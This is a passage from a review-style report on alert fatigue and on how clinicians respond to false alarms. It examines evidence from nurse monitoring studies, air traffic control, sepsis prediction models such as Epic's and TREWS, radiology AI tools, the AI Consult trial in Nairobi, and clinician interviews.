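| Potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| One nurse to one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with a year or more |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes for other children |
| Child had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if not |
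| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Most of these differences suggest that nurses judged how urgent each alarm was. They came sooner when the alarm type was more dangerous, when the child had already needed help, and when nobody was there to call them. In Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, Bonafide says the nurses did "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important". The effect of staffing suggests that workload also affected how quickly they came.

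Nurses with more than a year on the job may be slower to respond because they judge alarms better, or because a year of useless alarms has made them less responsive. The study looked back only two hours, so its null result does not rule out fatigue that builds up over months. It also covered a medical unit, so it cannot overturn the earlier finding in intensive care.

Nurses sometimes explain why they did not respond to an alarm. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that researchers observed nine nurses for 61 hours and recorded 45 alarms that sounded while the nurse was outside the patient's room. The nurses went in for a third of these alarms and said that the rest did not warrant a check. A fatigued nurse might say the same, so the explanation is convincing only if the nurses were usually right.

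### When an ignored alarm matters

Even good judgement can fail on the one alarm in a hundred that matters, and a ten-minute wait would be disastrous for a child whose heart is about to stop. In a commentary on the 2017 study, Sowan and Reed called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and feared that hospitals with fewer resources would do much worse.

Some evidence links unanswered alarms and alerts to serious harm. Bonafide and colleagues note that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, in which a patient dies or suffers serious harm, or could have. Ancker and colleagues cite several papers that associate overridden drug alerts with medication errors and serious harm, including death. One of these is a 2013 case report by Carspecken and colleagues.

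Investigations that begin with a harmed patient cannot measure how much harm alarm fatigue causes. If a nurse ignored a true alarm after dozens of useless ones, an investigator may well blame fatigue. But the same nurse may have ignored hundreds of other alarms with no ill effect, and nobody investigates those. Without knowing about them, the investigator cannot tell whether she had stopped telling true alarms from useless ones or usually did so well and made one unlucky mistake.

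Video studies include the harmless cases but too few dangerous ones. The 2017 study recorded about one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of filming, and some of those presumably sounded when a nurse was already in the room. Researchers would have to film for thousands of hours to compare how quickly nurses respond to actionable alarms after many useless alarms and after few.

### Air traffic controllers who did not cry wolf

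Air traffic control has a similar problem with false alerts, and researchers can use radar records to reconstruct what happened around each one. Controllers' software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect in 495 of these alerts. The data came from five facilities, according to a conference paper on the project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009).

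About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more true alerts or answered them later. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered overall, but there was no evidence that these included true ones. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

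The share of true alerts was almost the same as in the gauge experiment of Dixon and colleagues, where false alarms did slow people down. The same rate of false alerts therefore does not always produce the same behaviour. A likely reason is that controllers were watching the aircraft anyway and could usually see a conflict coming, while the students had another task and a gauge that was hard to read. The controllers' behaviour partly fits this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the absence of an alert, but they also complied less with the alerts they received.

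A nurse at the bedside can see the patient and often knows whether something is wrong before the alarm sounds, but a nurse down the corridor has only the alarm and perhaps a text message. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, the message contained only the room number and the word "monitor".

Five facilities are a small sample, and other counts suggest that false alerts can be much more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were unnecessary in centres that handle aircraft between airports. At a West African centre studied in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. A cry-wolf effect seems more likely there, but two true alerts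 are too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond.

### How to measure alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, but few say what would count as fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a usable definition in 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which is circular if the aim is to find out whether more alerts cause fatigue.

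Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences on how clinicians respond. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

A made-up example shows why both the baseline and the judgement of appropriateness are needed. Three hospitals each introduce an alert that fires 1,000 times a month, and after a year, staff at all three override 90% of the alerts.

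| Hospital | Alerts per month that warrant action | Of these, acted on (first month, after a year) | Other alerts acted on (first month, after a year) | Override rate (first month, after a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound judgement | 100 | 90, 90 | 410, 10 | 50%, 90% |
| Fatigue | 300 | 250, 80 | 250, 20 | 50%, 90% |
| Poor design | 300 | 85, 80 | 15, 20 | 90%, 90% |

At the hospital where staff override alerts out of sound judgement, they have learned to recognise the useless ones and still act on nearly all the others. At the hospital where they override alerts out of fatigue, they used to act on most of the alerts that mattered and now miss most of them. At the hospital where the alert is badly designed, staff never acted on many of the alerts that mattered, perhaps because the alert appears after the doctor has written the prescription, or shows a dangerous drug interaction in the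 same grey box as a trivial one.

After a year, the override rate is 90% in all three cases. Tracking it from the start would distinguish the badly designed alert from the other two, but not judgement from fatigue, because the rate rises from 50% to 90% in both. To tell judgement from fatigue, reviewers have to examine a sample of alerts from early and late in the year and decide which warranted action, preferably without knowing what the clinician did.

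The example also shows a weakness in the measure that Ray and colleagues propose, if it counts correct overrides as appropriate responses. In the first month, staff at the hospital with fatigue handled 700 alerts (70%) correctly, acting on 250 that mattered and dismissing 450 that did not. After a year they handled 760 (76%) correctly because they dismissed 680 useless alerts, but patients were less safe because staff acted on only 80 of the 300 alerts that mattered. Researchers should therefore report responses to alerts that warrant action separately from responses to the rest.

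Even that does not fully separate fatigue from poor design. Staff who are tired of a hospital's other alerts may ignore a new one from the first day, and the record would look like the bottom row of the table. The hospital could test this by removing useless alerts elsewhere and leaving the new one unchanged. If staff then acted on the new alert more often when it mattered, the other alerts were probably part of the problem. If the response improved only when the hospital changed the new alert's timing or wording, poor design would be the better explanation.

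Comparing override rates across types of alert gives an easier clue to whether fatigue is the cause. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type, since a fatigued clinician no longer distinguishes between them. In Boston, the rates varied by type. Clinicians were most likely to override suggestions to switch to a drug on an approved list and advice based on age, kidney function or allergies. They were evidently still distinguishing between types of alert, though not necessarily well. Ray and colleagues suspect that the clinicians underestimated warnings about drug interactions, either through misjudgement or because of how the warnings looked.

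How a hospital should respond to overrides depends on their cause. Ray and colleagues suggest that if staff underestimate drug-interaction warnings, emphasising how severe each interaction is may do more to prevent inappropriate overrides than making the warnings more specific. A hospital that assumed the cause was fatigue and restricted the warnings might instead leave some harmful interactions without any warning.

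## Predictive and diagnostic AI in daily clinical use

Besides alerts based on fixed rules, many hospitals now use software that has learned from past patients which combinations of measurements tend to precede an illness. This software uses far more information than a rule with a single limit, so it should raise fewer false alerts for the same number of cases caught. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for sepsis.

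### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, much worse than the company had reported.

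At the study's threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for every true one. It flagged patients who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (7%). Those were the patients an alert could have helped most, so the model added little to what clinicians were already doing.

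Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined cases by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. This can make a model look accurate because the orders are a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, but the resulting alert gives that doctor no new information.

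The accuracy of other sepsis alerts has varied widely. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite sensitivities from 10% to 100% and positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for alerts in emergency departments.

The number of alerts at a hospital can change quickly even when the software stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's model around the arrival of COVID-19. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

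The researchers did not measure accuracy during this period. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, so the share of true alerts may have risen. Nurses could still have received more alerts than they had time to answer.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

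| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

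The new version did better everywhere than the old one, which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But at least three-quarters of the patients flagged by the new version still did not have sepsis, and the right threshold differed greatly between hospitals. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37.

The last row of the table affects the sensitivity estimate. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care until the result of a standard blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. If we count these patients as misses, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Counting them all as misses may be too harsh, since doctors probably recognised some of them on arrival.

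When the model caught a case, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, depending on the health system. That left time to act earlier, but it does not show that anyone did. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

Because the alerts were live, they could also have influenced the diagnoses used to judge them. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert persuaded a doctor to order both for someone whose organs were failing for another reason, a false alert would appear in the data as a correct one. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a miss. Wong, Currey and colleagues think that any distortion was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, and all the hospitals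 had already been using alerts from the first version.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying the second version at three hospitals near Boston while it ran silently. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They used a score of 25, the threshold Epic suggested for initial testing, and did not tune the model to their hospitals.

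When each hospitalisation counted once, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When each hourly score was judged by whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The first method favors the model. It records one false alert for a patient without sepsis who stays above the threshold all day, however many alerts the staff receive. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset and leaves out earlier false alerts. Half the patients without sepsis also stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert. The count per patient is still useful to a hospital that puts each flagged patient on a watch list once, but the hourly count is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives repeated alerts.

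Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, and the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an alert too early, so the mute blocked alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. In a similar simulation, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share of alerts that were correct (PPV) remained low. Neither simulation could show whether an early alert would have led staff to watch the patient more closely. If it would have, muting the later alert might do little harm.

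False alerts were also more common among older patients. At the Boston hospitals, the model would have flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but less than 1% of those under 34. Staff on a ward for older people could therefore have a much worse opinion of the software than colleagues on other wards.

### TREWS, a system whose alerts clinicians reviewed

Clinicians sometimes respond to sepsis alerts. Five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which prompts a clinician to open each alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. At one of these hospitals, TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

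Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 6.7% of them. It flagged 82% of the 9,805 visits with sepsis, and about a quarter of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. These figures seem to include patients who were already receiving antibiotics when the alert appeared, so they are not directly comparable with those for Epic's model. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the flagged visits, and for 73% within three hours.

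The next table, calculated from the published totals, shows how they judged the alerts they evaluated.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician did not confirm it | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones. Sepsis was present in 27% of the visits they evaluated and 51% of those they confirmed, so they were clearly telling true alerts from false ones. In Sorkin and Woods's terms, the clinicians were working as the second stage of the detector, though they also rejected 2,200 true alerts. Some of those rejections may have been right at the time, since sepsis can develop after an alert.

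Clinicians were less likely to review an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits either overload or fatigue. They were more likely to review it promptly if they worked in the emergency department or had recently used the system. Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if a clinician dismissed it or nobody reviewed it in that time.

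A second study followed 590,736 patients at the same hospitals and analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

This does not prove that prompt confirmation saved lives. In the first study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts when the patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or had other severe acute problems, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. Such patients might have died more often no matter how quickly clinicians responded. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in the record, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. The faster antibiotics have a similar explanation, since a doctor convinced that a patient has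 sepsis will usually order antibiotics soon, with or without an alert.

Every patient in the comparison was also in a hospital that used TREWS, so even if prompt confirmation helped, the study could not show how these patients would have fared without the system. To find out, researchers would have to introduce TREWS on randomly chosen wards and compare all patients there, including those it never flagged, with patients on other wards.

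A hospital's earlier experience may affect how staff respond to a new system. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where the first sepsis alerts had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team therefore chose a stricter threshold for its next model and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, slightly below its target of 80%.

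### Trials of sepsis alerts

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure what happens to patients. Of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, only three went beyond diagnostic accuracy: the TREWS study, a comparison of patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and a randomised trial. Research on AI in treatment decisions has a similar gap. Strong and colleagues found that only four of 26 such studies measured patients' clinical outcomes in real care.

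Before-and-after studies can make software look more effective than it is when the software affects who receives a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a month and 20 of them die. After it installs an alert, doctors also diagnose 25 patients a month with milder sepsis who would have survived anyway. Mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 20% to 16%, although the alert has not saved anyone. A new treatment protocol or better staffing in the same month could also lower mortality.

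In the randomised trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. The gap narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points by the third hour.

In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients at MetroHealth to usual care with or without alerts from Epic's first model. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

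A model with many false alerts can therefore still speed up treatment if somebody is ready to respond to its alerts. The pharmacists' involvement may have mattered as much as the predictions, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Faster treatment for patients with sepsis also doesn't show how many other patients received antibiotics they did not need. The Johns Hopkins researchers said they had no good way to measure this.

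### Marks on mammograms and brain scans

Radiologists worked with imperfect machine output for years before sepsis models became common. US clinics began using computer-aided detection, the older mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues tested, in the late 1990s. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

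These results came from film mammograms and from radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The loss of specificity had disappeared (91.6% with the software and 91.4% without), perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss false marks or because the software had improved. There was still no sign of a benefit, as sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

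Neither study assigned the software at random, so radiologists who used it may have differed from those who did not. Lehman and colleagues also compared radiologists with themselves, which reduces this problem. Radiologists who sometimes read with the software and sometimes without it were less sensitive when they used it, although they may have used it for different kinds of patients. This result fits the laboratory finding that readers can miss cancers the software leaves unmarked. In contrast, the Swedish randomised trial of newer AI found more cancers without loss of specificity.

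Software that looks for bleeding in the brain checks many scans, few of which show a bleed. Before the survey reported in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) had evaluated such a tool in a US network whose radiologists read scans remotely. About 2.7% of some 58,000 head scans showed a bleed. The tool caught 76% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 8% of the scans without one, but only 21% of the scans it flagged showed a bleed. Radiologists took about a minute longer to read each of the 4,464 wrongly flagged scans than scans the tool had correctly left unflagged, which added roughly 77 hours in total.

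The tool also correctly flagged 1,192 scans with bleeds. The evaluation used the radiologists' own reports to decide which scans had bleeds, so it could not show how many they would have missed without the tool, or how many both they and the tool missed. Falsely flagged scans may be harder to read even without the flag, because of calcium deposits or blurring, so some of the extra minute may be due to the scan rather than the flag.

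### AI Consult in Nairobi

Language models can comment on a whole consultation, which gives them many more opportunities to raise an alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment as they fill in a patient's record.

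AI Consult grades its response by colour. Green means it found no concern. Yellow means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. The researchers measured the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last response on some part of the visit was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference.

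Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and began an active rollout in March. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians in using the tool, and managers told each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Independent physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing which visits had involved AI Consult. They found errors less often in the group with the tool, and the table shows by how much.

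| Type of error | First month | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (could be chance) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (could be chance) | 13% fewer |

In absolute terms, the last figure is a fall in treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 49%. This is augmentation, but the study cannot show complementarity because it did not test GPT-4o alone.

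Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement after the first month to the active rollout, but during that month Penda also revised the alerts and fixed a delay that had stopped advice from arriving in time, and clinicians gained experience. Comparing the two periods cannot separate these causes. The comparison between groups is stronger because Penda assigned clinicians at random, but from March it compares clinicians who had the tool and coaching in its use with clinicians who had neither.

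The ratings also depended on what clinicians wrote down. A clinician who wants to clear a red alert about missing vital signs may measure them, or may start recording measurements she already took. Either would count as an improvement, but only taking new measurements changes the patient's care. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the response, but not among those who couldn't. The researchers present this as learning, but it could also reflect more complete records.

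The physicians' ratings also roughly indicate how well the colours matched real problems. The next table shows how often the physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour, including visits where the tool ran silently.

| Last response | History-taking | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

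These percentages leave out any problem that the clinician fixed after a warning, so they are not the PPV of the alerts. They still suggest that warnings about treatment deserved attention. The colours were not useful for tests, where visits that ended in red had no more errors than those that ended in green. A third of the visits with a green response on treatment contained a treatment error, so clinicians who took green to mean that all was well would often have been wrong. The physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

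Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Its safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they cover only problems that staff noticed. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

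By the end of the 11-week study, the tenth of clinicians who responded best to the warnings left no visits in red. Those who left the most visits in red improved at first but slipped back while the coaching was still going on, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged. The study was too short to show whether other clinicians would also slip back once managers stopped tracking their rates.

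## What clinicians report in surveys and interviews

Records of how clinicians respond to alerts rarely show their reasons, so the researchers in Nairobi could only suspect that some clinicians had disengaged. Surveys and interviews can suggest those reasons, because researchers ask clinicians directly what they think of false alerts and misses, and why they stop using a system. However, clinicians may be wrong about how they behave.

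### Radiologists and a brain-bleed detector

Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed radiologists in the US network whose brain-bleed detector they had evaluated earlier. The radiologists could see the tool's marks while they read scans. Sixty-five answered anonymously, including 23 specialists in brain imaging. The researchers do not report how many they invited, so the response rate is unknown. The table shows how many agreed or strongly agreed with 11 of the 15 statements, which are shortened here.

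| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| It rarely misses important bleeds | 43.1% |
| False positives are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The extra time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The tool has shortened my reading time | 10.8% |
| It makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I trust it when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
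| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I look less carefully when it finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override it | 32.3% |
| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

The 33.8% counts only respondents who agreed, and some of the rest may have been neutral rather than convinced that the tool was worth the time. Brain-imaging specialists were more likely than other radiologists to say that false positives outweighed the benefits (52% versus 24%), though the groups were small.

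The complaints about false positives fit the earlier evaluation, in which most flags were false. The first row of the table is more surprising, because the tool had caught about three-quarters of bleeds, yet only a third of the radiologists agreed that it caught most of them. Some may have thought the statement was about how often its flags were right. Or the false positives may have lowered their opinion of the tool as a whole, much as false alarms in the laboratory made students distrust an aid when it gave no alarm.

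In optional written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false positives and four about missed bleeds. They blamed many of the false positives on calcium deposits, movement and other distortions in the image. Radiologists had many more false positives to complain about, since the earlier evaluation had found about 12 for every miss, and misses are also harder to notice.

### Trusting the tool only when it agrees

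Half the radiologists trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. This matters for complementarity because a tool that agrees with a radiologist rarely changes her answer. If she kept her own view in every disagreement, she would be exactly as accurate with the tool as without it. Algorithmic Correction would fail, and there would be no augmentation and therefore no complementarity.

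However, radiologists who distrust a flag may still have good reason to check it. Suppose they had at first overlooked 5% of the 1,192 bleeds that the tool correctly flagged, or about 60, and had correctly judged all 4,464 wrongly flagged scans to be clear. When the tool flagged a scan that they thought was clear, it would have been right only about once in 75 times. They would have had good reason to trust their own view over the flag, but also to look again. If each second look took a minute and revealed any bleed, they would have found one overlooked bleed for every 75 minutes of checking.

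A radiologist who took a second look after a flag would change her answer because she had seen the bleed herself, even if she did not trust the tool. The survey did not ask about second looks, but the 35.4% who said the tool made them less likely to overlook a bleed may have been taking them. The 3.1% therefore probably understates how often a flag leads a radiologist to change her answer.

In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed radiologists at one hospital in Amsterdam and one in Zurich about what makes them trust AI. Of the 23 they invited, 18 agreed, and all had used AI in clinical work or research. Nine wanted AI as a second reader to check their findings, which would improve their accuracy only if they sometimes changed their minds when the AI's findings differed. Fifteen stressed the need for human oversight, typically with the radiologist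 making the final decision.

Seventeen of the 18 radiologists said accuracy and reliability were important to their trust, and all said speed affected whether they would use a tool. Three said they would tolerate some false positives if they could check them quickly and the tool might catch something they would miss, such as a blood clot in the lung. Two would reject even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down too much, while three would give up some time if patients benefited.

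### Clinicians and managers in Boston

People who manage alerts may worry more about misses than the clinicians who receive the alerts do. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital about pop-ups that clinicians must deal with before continuing their work. Fifteen were clinicians who receive the pop-ups, including nine trainee doctors. The other seven helped approve, design or maintain them.

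The clinicians found some medication alerts helpful. But they said so many pop-ups were false or irrelevant that they had lost trust in pop-ups generally and overrode most of them, whether or not they were appropriate. They rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and one clinician did not think an alert had ever helped them catch a new case. A model like the one tested at Michigan, which seldom flagged patients whose treatment was late, could easily leave that impression.

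These clinicians accepted false positives when the danger was serious, but wanted fewer of them for minor problems. The people who managed the alerts said that the hospital's safety leaders generally favoured sensitive alerts, fearing that without a pop-up somebody would miss something, and that a patient would be harmed or the Joint Commission would cite the hospital. One manager said that colleagues did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted.

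This supports the earlier suggestion that fear of blame leads designers to set thresholds low, although some of the evidence is second-hand because the managers were describing colleagues' views. Distrust between managers and clinicians could also reinforce itself. A manager who sees clinicians ignoring alerts may decide they need more interruptions, and clinicians may then ignore even more alerts.

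The hospital's administrators counted an alert as a success if it appeared under the conditions set in its rules and gave accurate information, but clinicians wanted it to improve their decisions and their patients' outcomes. One member of the information systems team considered an acceptance rate of 20% very good.

Once a month, that team reviews alerts with very low acceptance rates, usually 1% or less. But the committees that approved these alerts often resist changing or removing them, and the hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts a month.

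### Fatigue as a matter of degree

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. No doctor reported being fatigued by every alert or being completely unaffected. Fatigue varied with the type of alert and the circumstances, and was often worse under time pressure and on shifts outside normal hours. One doctor said it came in waves when tasks built up.

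The doctors described fatigue in several ways. Sometimes they did not notice an alert at all, and sometimes they recognised it from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading it properly. At other times they read it but had to work hard to understand it and decide what to do, which they consistently found tiring. But they often did not feel fatigued by alerts they dismissed on sight, and many believed they could judge such alerts quickly and well.

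A doctor who dismisses 100 alerts unread may therefore report little fatigue, while one who studies every alert may report a lot. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure fatigue, and recommend also asking clinicians about it. Asking them makes sense if a hospital wants to reduce the strain on its doctors, but it is less useful for protecting patients, because the doctors most likely to miss an important alert may be the ones who feel no fatigue.

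The doctors complained about alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that arrived several at a time, but seldom blamed the number of alerts alone. Their complaint about repetition fits the lower acceptance rates among New York clinicians who received more repeats. Some doctors had become more careful after making a mistake, but said they would probably return to their old habit.

New doctors also learned from colleagues how to treat alerts. One described watching others complain and click through them. A new doctor who copies this could ignore alerts from the first day, before overload or desensitisation develops. A low initial response rate may therefore reflect the ward's habits as well as the alert's design.

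Some doctors said they had seen patients miss doses or receive prescriptions for drugs they were allergic to, and linked these errors to alert fatigue. The researchers did not check these accounts against records. As far as they knew, the doctors had used only rule-based alerts, so experience with AI alerts might differ.

### Distrust carried over to new alerts

One junior doctor spoke of becoming "suspicious of alerts in general". If distrust spreads from one alert to others, a hospital's old alerts could affect how staff treat a new and better one. Gold, Bunce and colleagues (2017), in *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon*, found signs of this at clinics around Portland. The clinics had introduced alerts for patients with diabetes who had no current prescription for certain heart-protecting drugs that guidelines recommended for them.

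Researchers observed work at the clinics and interviewed staff over three years. They often heard that earlier alerts, unrelated to the study, had been inaccurate and had left staff with an ingrained mistrust of all alerts. A nurse said the problem was "not about the tool" but about the history. The new alerts also made mistakes. For example, they treated any prescription more than a year old as inactive, which annoyed a clinician who deliberately wrote two-year prescriptions.

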